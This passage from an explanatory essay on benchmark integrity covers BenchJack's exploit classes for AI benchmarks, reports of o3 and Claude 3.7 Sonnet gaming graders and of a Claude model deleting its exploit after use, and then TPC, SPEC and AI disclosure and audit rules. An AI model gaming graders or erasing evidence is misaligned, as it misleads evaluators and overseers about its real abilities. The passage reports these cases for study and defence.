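Evaluators can also look for loopholes before they test any model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to earn the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, tried it on ten benchmarks. It got nearly perfect scores on nine, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. It also identified 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

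- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent controls.
- The agent's answer can contain instructions that influence an AI judge.
- The grader accepts text that only loosely matches the answer.
- Gaps in the scoring logic give credit for undone work.
- The grader relies on test reports that the agent can alter.
- The agent has permissions it doesn't need.

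Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to how serious they are, since one flaw in the program that grades every task may matter more than flaws in a hundred individual tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could get credit for almost every task, but CAISI found successful cheating in about 0.3 percent of transcripts. A published score on a vulnerable benchmark may therefore involve no cheating. The risk depends on the task as well as the model. METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the grader in more than 30 percent of runs in one set of tests. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the rate reached 100 percent on certain tasks where the model could see how the grader worked.

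Wang and colleagues then had another agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, much as Nvidia's later driver had overcome Futuremark's patch. Only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks. Two more rounds of repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 percent in those four, and to zero in two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The other six need a new design because they have deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader together.

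A result of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but a better search might find some. In an earlier audit, which Buntz describes, the same group could exploit only 73 percent of OSWorld. By the time of the paper, the figure was above 90 percent.

### False alarms and harder tasks

Even an accurate reviewer produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat successfully in 20 of 10,000 transcripts. A reviewer that catches 90 percent of the cheating and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest transcripts will flag 18 real cases and about 100 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. The reviewer is still worth using, because people then have to check about 118 transcripts instead of 10,000, but publishing its raw count as a cheating rate would overstate the cheating about sixfold.

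Unclear rules cause false alarms too. CAISI had told agents not to look up "any additional information" about a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code a normal part of the work. It had also not told them that they could not look up Cybench answers. Clearer rules reduced false alarms and made comparisons between models fairer, since a model that reads an ambiguous rule strictly would otherwise score lower than one that reads it loosely.

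Perturbations raise false alarms when they make a task harder. If a tester renames a variable from `tax_rate` to `x7`, a model that has memorized the program may do worse, but so may an honest programmer who relied on the name. The excess-drop formula helps only if the change would add the same difficulty for the comparison model. A weaker model might lose fewer points because it was already failing the tasks that became harder.

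Another remedy is to make many versions of the test. Suppose a tester writes 19 new versions by the same process that produced the original, with equally informative names. If a model has no special knowledge of the original, each of the 20 versions is equally likely to get its highest score, so the original will come first only 5 percent of the time. This method doesn't require a comparison model, but the versions must be equally hard, and the contamination tests with rewritten questions showed how much work that takes.

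### Hidden work that leaves no trace

Transcript review can't detect an answer that a model remembers from training, because recalling it requires no visible action, but a probe for memorized text sometimes can. An agent may also remove the evidence. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos Preview run in which the model deleted its exploit after using it. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping the logs where the agent can't reach them.

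Some hidden work would go undetected by any test that only asks questions and examines the answers. Perturbing a test exposes preparation that helps more with the original version than with the altered one. If the preparation helps equally with both, the score doesn't change. Hellman's table works on any key, so changing the key would never reveal the work of building the table. Similarly, new questions wouldn't show how much a developer spent on training a model.

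The same is true of discarded attempts. A model that a company chose from 27 private variants gives the same answers it would have given if it had been the only one, so even new votes wouldn't reveal that the other 26 existed.

Response time may reveal computation or human help during the test. A tester could have sent the shopping app Nate 5,000 orders at 3 a.m. Manila time and watched for delays, though enough workers on the night shift would have prevented them. A system that makes many attempts in parallel, as o3 did on ARC-AGI-1, can also use far more computation without a matching increase in response time. To learn how much work went into such an answer, an evaluator needs the provider's records, such as computing logs and payrolls.

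## Disclosure, auditing and penalties

Evaluators can use computing logs and payrolls only if someone is required to disclose them, and readers benefit only if someone checks them. Between 1989 and 1993, the TPC developed rules for disclosure and auditing, each addressing a problem that the earlier rules had not solved.

### How the TPC's rules grew

In the TP1 era, rivals might suspect a vendor of shrinking the database, but they had no document that could prove it. TPC-A therefore introduced the *full disclosure report*, a public document that must accompany a database benchmark result. The TPC's policies (2015) require the report and its supporting files to be detailed enough for another member to recreate the result. They include source code, configuration files and any price quotes from other suppliers.

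Rivals complained as soon as vendors published results, but nobody was responsible for judging the complaints. Shanley describes how the TPC solved this during 1990 and 1991 by letting companies and the public bring challenges to its Technical Advisory Board, which until then had only given advice. The board investigates each challenge and makes a recommendation, which the full council votes on. If the council finds a significant violation, the TPC removes the result from its official list.

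The TPC's 2015 policies give members 60 days to challenge any part of a new result. The review continues even if the vendor withdraws the result, so a company can't publicize an invalid score and then withdraw it to avoid a ruling. If a fault is insignificant, the vendor may keep the result but must explain the fault and estimate its effect within 30 days. Once the TPC has accepted a result, members can challenge it only over the system's price, the availability of its parts, fraud or another serious violation. The TPC limits these later challenges because, it says, results soon lose their commercial importance.

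The challenge process covered results, but not what companies said about them. By the spring of 1991, several companies were running advertising campaigns that went well beyond their results. In June the TPC adopted its Fair Use rules, which require "fidelity, candor, and due diligence" in publicity. The 2015 version requires each claim to be verifiable from public information by a person who knows the subject but isn't an expert.

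All of these rules applied only after a result was public. The 1993 dispute over Oracle's discrete transactions convinced the TPC that this was too late, because a bad result would harm competitors and the TPC's own credibility before the TPC could withdraw it. That autumn it began certifying auditors, who must approve a result before the vendor publishes it. Candidates normally have to score at least 85 percent on a written exam, work as an apprentice to an existing auditor, and pass an interview.

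The vendor chooses the auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly, so a strict auditor risks losing business. Auditors also concentrate on the vendor's methods and don't have to verify every fact in the report. The TPC therefore warns that an audit "does not guarantee compliance". Rivals, by contrast, gain from finding faults and can search the full disclosure report for them, so the 60-day challenge period is a valuable second check.

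Auditing is also expensive, and the TPC has a cheaper option for its simpler "Express" benchmarks, which vendors run with a kit the TPC supplies. A small board of experts, rather than an auditor, may approve these results. The board has at most ten business days to review a result, and if it doesn't finish in time, the result counts as approved.

### Oracle's advertisement

On 27 August 2009 Oracle began advertising in *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist* that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a system for which IBM had published a TPC-C result. Oracle promised to publish its own result on 14 October. TPC's *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation* (2009) explains that the advertisement broke the Fair Use rules because Oracle had no published result to support it. The TPC ordered Oracle to stop running it.

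*Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad* (Preimesberger, 2009) reports that the TPC also fined Oracle $10,000. A TPC spokesman told Preimesberger that the council had fined companies before but had never made a fine public.

Oracle's system did beat IBM's when the result came out that autumn. But in August, readers could not check the claim, and IBM could not examine the configuration or the price. If the TPC had allowed the advertisement because it might turn out to be true, any company could have advertised a result it hoped to get.

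The $10,000 fine was about a tenth of a percent of the price of a single TPC-C system, which Fujitsu (2008) priced at $8,950,005. The public reprimand and the order to withdraw the advertisement probably mattered more. Under the 2015 policies, fines for major violations range from $500 to $10,000, and only a member with another major Fair Use violation in the previous four years can be fined more than $2,000. The TPC can also suspend some of a member's voting rights if the member doesn't pay, or begin proceedings to expel it.

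### System pricing

A vendor can raise its score by adding expensive memory or hundreds of disks, and a reader who sees only the score won't notice. The TPC exposes such additions with *system pricing*, which requires the vendor to publish the price of the whole system, including several years of maintenance. Price per unit of performance is one of the main results, alongside speed. The TPC's *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that most people at first assume the price covers only the main computer, although a TPC-C price also included terminals, communications equipment, database software and backup storage.

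Vendors soon found ways to lower the published price. Morgan (2004), in *New TPC Benchmarks Are on the Horizon*, describes how vendors created special low-cost terminals when the rules required the price to include terminals. Later they gave "large systems" discounts of up to 40 or 50 percent, which ordinary customers could seldom get. In 2004 the TPC's members agreed to show the discount on each component and to use the price for a single unit. In February 2005 the TPC approved one set of pricing rules for all its benchmarks.

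Software licence terms could also make a system look cheaper. In 2003 two TPC-C results came from nearly the same 64-processor Hewlett-Packard server, one running Oracle's database and the other Microsoft's. The Oracle system was 17 percent faster and cost $8.28 for each order per minute, compared with $7.16 for the Microsoft system. Bekker (2003) points out in *High-end Microsoft Stack Cheaper Than TPC Comparison Suggests* that the Oracle price included only a three-year licence, at $964,500, while the Microsoft price covered a permanent one. A permanent Oracle licence would have cost $1.92 million and raised the figure to $9.44, making the Oracle system 32 percent more expensive per unit of performance than the Microsoft system, instead of 16 percent.

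The TPC's rules allowed the three-year licence, and Oracle was still using one in 2009. IT Market Strategy's *Additional Caveats Obscure Oracle’s TPC Benchmark* (2009) repeats a complaint from an IBM product manager that Oracle had also based its price on a very basic support plan. The plan allowed up to ten requests per server, all through a website, and included no telephone support or upgrades. IBM was a competitor, but the complaint was reasonable, because a company that depends on a very fast database is unlikely to choose that plan.

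Version 2.9.0 of the TPC's pricing rules requires an itemized price that any customer could get. It prohibits prices designed mainly for the benchmark and lists warning signs of them, much like the list in Clause 0.2. For rented cloud computers, a vendor that has to give a three-year price multiplies the hourly rent by the 26,280 hours in three years, so it reports about $1.3 million for a system that rents for $50 an hour.

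TPC's *Third Party Pricing Guideline* requires the published price to stay within 2 percent of what a customer would pay and to include round-the-clock maintenance with a four-hour response time. It also suggests a perturbation test for discounts, in which a customer asks a different salesperson for a system with 5 percent more of some components. If the discount is genuine, the customer should get a similar one.

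Even under strict rules, prices are harder to verify than speeds. Huppler, then the TPC's chairman, wrote in *Price and the TPC* (2010) that the best evidence for a price is that somebody has paid it. But systems built for the benchmark had far more disks and memory than most customers needed, so few people bought anything like them. The price also left out electricity, floor space, training, downtime and the cost of writing applications. He proposed requiring permanent licences and five years of better support, and pricing only part of the equipment, to match what customers typically install.

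### SPEC's reliance on reproduction

SPEC has no independent auditors for its processor benchmarks and states in its rules that it assumes testers are honest. Testers must describe every condition that affects performance, including what each compiler setting does. They must also use components that customers can obtain, so that others can buy the same system and get roughly the same score.

A committee of peers reviews results before SPEC publishes them on its website. Testers may publish elsewhere without this review, but any SPEC member can then ask for the raw file from the run. The tester has ten working days to supply it, and its contents become public. SPEC gives the example of a company that claims a score of 1,000. The file shows that the company's machine used 50 chips, so a rival can advertise that its machine scores 999 with only 25.

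If a tester seems to have broken the rules, SPEC can investigate and require a new test. It can also mark results as noncompliant, and in effect did so when it attached warnings to results from the Intel compiler. Unlike the TPC, SPEC lets companies publish estimated performance scores if each number is marked "est." or "estimated".

This system costs less than auditing, and it works well against invented scores because anyone with the equipment can repeat the test. It is less effective against benchmark specials. Anyone who ran the Intel compiler on the same machine would have got the same inflated score on xalancbmk, which would have seemed to confirm the result. SPEC's peer reviewers had also let some 2,600 of these results through.

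MLPerf entrants review one another's results, and MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies that skip this review to write "unverified" beside every score. A company that breaks the guidelines has three business days to take down the offending material. MLCommons can also correct the claim publicly, ban the company from submitting results, or permanently mark its results as noncompliant. MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, so companies must follow its terms to advertise an MLPerf score.

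### Reporting rules for AI

Most AI developers publish scores in a *system card*, a document released with a new model that describes its abilities, risks and safeguards. The developer decides which tests to include, runs most of them and chooses how much detail to give. Some cards are candid, such as one in which Anthropic explained which BrowseComp answers it had rerun after finding leaks. But no common rule requires such details, and no outside body has to approve the scores.

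System cards also often compare a developer's model with its rivals' models, and the developer has little reason to bring out the rivals' best performance. Under TPC rules, a company that tests a competitor's product without permission must wait 60 days before publicizing the result. During that time, TPC members can object that the company did not make "a good faith effort to achieve an optimal result". An equivalent rule for AI would give a developer time, before a comparison was published, to show that a rival had tested its model with a poor scaffold.

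ARC Prize comes closer to the TPC's auditors. Under its testing policy, it verifies scores by running models itself on unpublished tasks. It also reports costs, but it still depends on developers for some information. When it first published o3's results in December 2024, it left out the dollar cost of the larger run at OpenAI's request. It did report how much more compute that run used than the smaller one, so readers could roughly estimate the cost.

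NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmarks covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test and report the results. It gives careful evaluators a shared checklist, but it is voluntary, and NIST doesn't review published scores.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific reporting standard for tests of whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to describe the test questions, the grading, the elicitation, the uncertainty in the score, how well people do on the same test, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. A reader can use the standard to check which items a system card omits, but not whether what it reports is true.

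The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further for the most capable models. Developers who sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its evaluations, and must usually bring in independent evaluators. They may skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone suitable. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, under which fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public may see only a summary of the report, so rivals and university researchers can't examine it the way TPC members can examine a full disclosure report.

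| | What the public receives | Who checks it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC | Full disclosure report | An auditor, then rivals | Withdrawal, fine or expulsion |
| SPEC CPU | Score with all settings | Peers, if the tester submits it | New test or noncompliant mark |
| System cards | What the developer includes | Nobody has to | None specific to scores |
| ARC Prize | Score and cost | ARC Prize runs the test | Loss of a verified score |
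| NIST guidance | What the evaluator includes | Nobody has to | None |
| STREAM | Details of the test and its results | Readers can spot missing items | None |
| EU code | At most a summary in many cases | AI Office and often outside evaluators | Fines under the AI Act |

The EU code has the largest penalties, but it covers severe risks. A company that exaggerates how well its agent repairs accounting software would probably face no penalty under it.

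### FrontierMath

Benchmark makers may also have something to disclose, such as who funded them. Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about a quarter of them; earlier models had solved about 2 percent. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known this.

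*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems from Epoch and owned them. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems, and was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

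There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. Epoch later tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 percent. This doesn't show that the earlier score was inflated, because Epoch tested a different model, with a different scaffold and a different selection of problems.

A vendor's access to a test can be acceptable if its competitors have the same access and buyers know about it. This is true of the TPC's benchmarks. TPC members write and pay for them, and every vendor knows the queries. With FrontierMath, one developer had access that its competitors lacked, and readers learned of it only after they had seen the score.

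The 50 withheld solutions are a useful safeguard, but they could reveal only a large effect. If a model solves about 25 percent of the problems, the standard error of the difference between its scores on 250 problems and another 50 is about 6.7 points. A gap of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 two developers gave outsiders much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

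OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These assessors may be able to check claims that no outsider could, such as what a model was trained on or how a company monitors its agents. But their job is to investigate and report, while a TPC auditor must approve each result before the vendor can publish it. A developer could release a system card with unaudited scores while an assessor was investigating a different question. The agreed scope of an assessment therefore matters as much as the right to publish.

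An AI developer chooses its assessors, as a database vendor chooses its auditor. But the TPC decides which auditors vendors may choose from and can revoke an auditor's certification, while AI has no common body with that power. The TPC's auditors keep a vendor's secrets, but once the vendor files its report, they may discuss everything in it and how they verified it. An AI assessor whose report has redactions could do something similar by stating whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

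### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have several reasons for not publishing every detail of how they build their models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, training compute and method of building the dataset, citing competition and safety. A rival that knew which data worked best could save a lot of money on experiments, and detailed methods could help a reckless group build a dangerous model. Training data may also include private information or material that the developer has promised its supplier not to share. A list of sources could also help copyright owners sue, though developers seldom give that reason.

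These are good reasons not to publish a complete training recipe, but a benchmark disclosure needs much less. The TPC required vendors to disclose how they had set up and tuned Oracle's database for the test, but it never made Oracle publish the source code. The TPC lets competitors copy the disclosed methods, though only for TPC benchmarks. Similarly, a developer can say that it trained a model on 12,000 repair tasks without releasing any of them.

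The comparison with databases is imperfect because training data contributes much more to a model's value than benchmark settings do to a database's. A rival might learn something even from the number of practice tasks. In such cases, the developer could show the records to an auditor in confidence and publish only the auditor's conclusion.

Secrecy about compute is harder to justify for the compute used to run the test itself. Customers can measure how many tokens a released model uses on their own tasks, so publishing the number for a benchmark reveals little to competitors. A developer has more reason to withhold figures before release, when it may not have set a price, but it can still publish the number of tokens and add the price later.

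### A one-page disclosure

Suppose a company called Larch sells an agent that repairs accounting software. It advertises a score of 64 percent on a public benchmark of 200 repair tasks and publishes this page with it:

| Item | Larch's disclosure | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 128 of 200 tasks | Outsiders |
| Task-specific training | 12,000 similar tasks, at a cost of $900,000 | An auditor with access |
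| Exact copies in training data | 3 of the 200 tasks, all of which the agent solved | An auditor with access |
| Reworded copies in training data | None | Nobody at present |
| Scaffold | Code and prompts published, same settings for every task | Outsiders |
| Human help before the test | Two engineers spent six weeks on the scaffold | An auditor with access |
| Human help during the test | None | An auditor with access |
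| Attempts | Three per task; the agent chose one before grading | An auditor with access |
| Earlier full runs | Three, scoring 52, 57 and 61 percent | An auditor with access |
| Unlisted full runs | None | Nobody at present |
| Tokens | 1.8 billion in the final run | An auditor with access |
| Cost | $7,200, at the public price of $4 per million tokens | Outsiders |
| Failures | 41 wrong repairs, 19 over budget, 12 crashes; all records published | Outsiders |

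Outsiders can check the score by repeating the test for about $7,200, because the tasks are public and the agent is for sale. They can also check Larch's arithmetic and price list, but the cost of the original run depends on a token count that only an auditor can confirm.

Readers can also use the page to adjust Larch's claim. Without the three copied tasks, the agent solved 125 of 197, or 63.5 percent, so exact copies hardly affected the score. The final run cost $56.25 per solved task. If each earlier run cost as much, Larch spent $28,800 on test runs, or $225 per task solved in the final run. The $56.25 figure is the relevant one for a customer using the finished agent, while a company building a similar agent should expect to spend closer to $225 per solved task, plus the cost of training and engineering.

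The score rose by 12 points during the earlier runs, while the engineers were improving the scaffold and testing it on the same 200 tasks. Some of their changes may help with any accounting program, and others may suit only these tasks. Testing on new tasks would help to separate the two.

An auditor wouldn't have to read all 600 attempts. If engineers had secretly helped with a tenth of them, a random sample of 30 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of those. This works only if Larch's logs are complete, so the auditor should also compare them with the computing bills.

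No one can fully verify the two claims marked "nobody at present", because both are claims that something doesn't exist. An auditor could find some reworded tasks by searching the training data for text with similar meanings, but no search can show that there are none. Larch could also have made a full run on rented computers under another name. A public benchmark can't prevent that, but an organizer who keeps the tasks private and runs every test can count the runs. Larch would then have to send its agent to the organizer each time it wanted a score, and the organizer could publish all four results.
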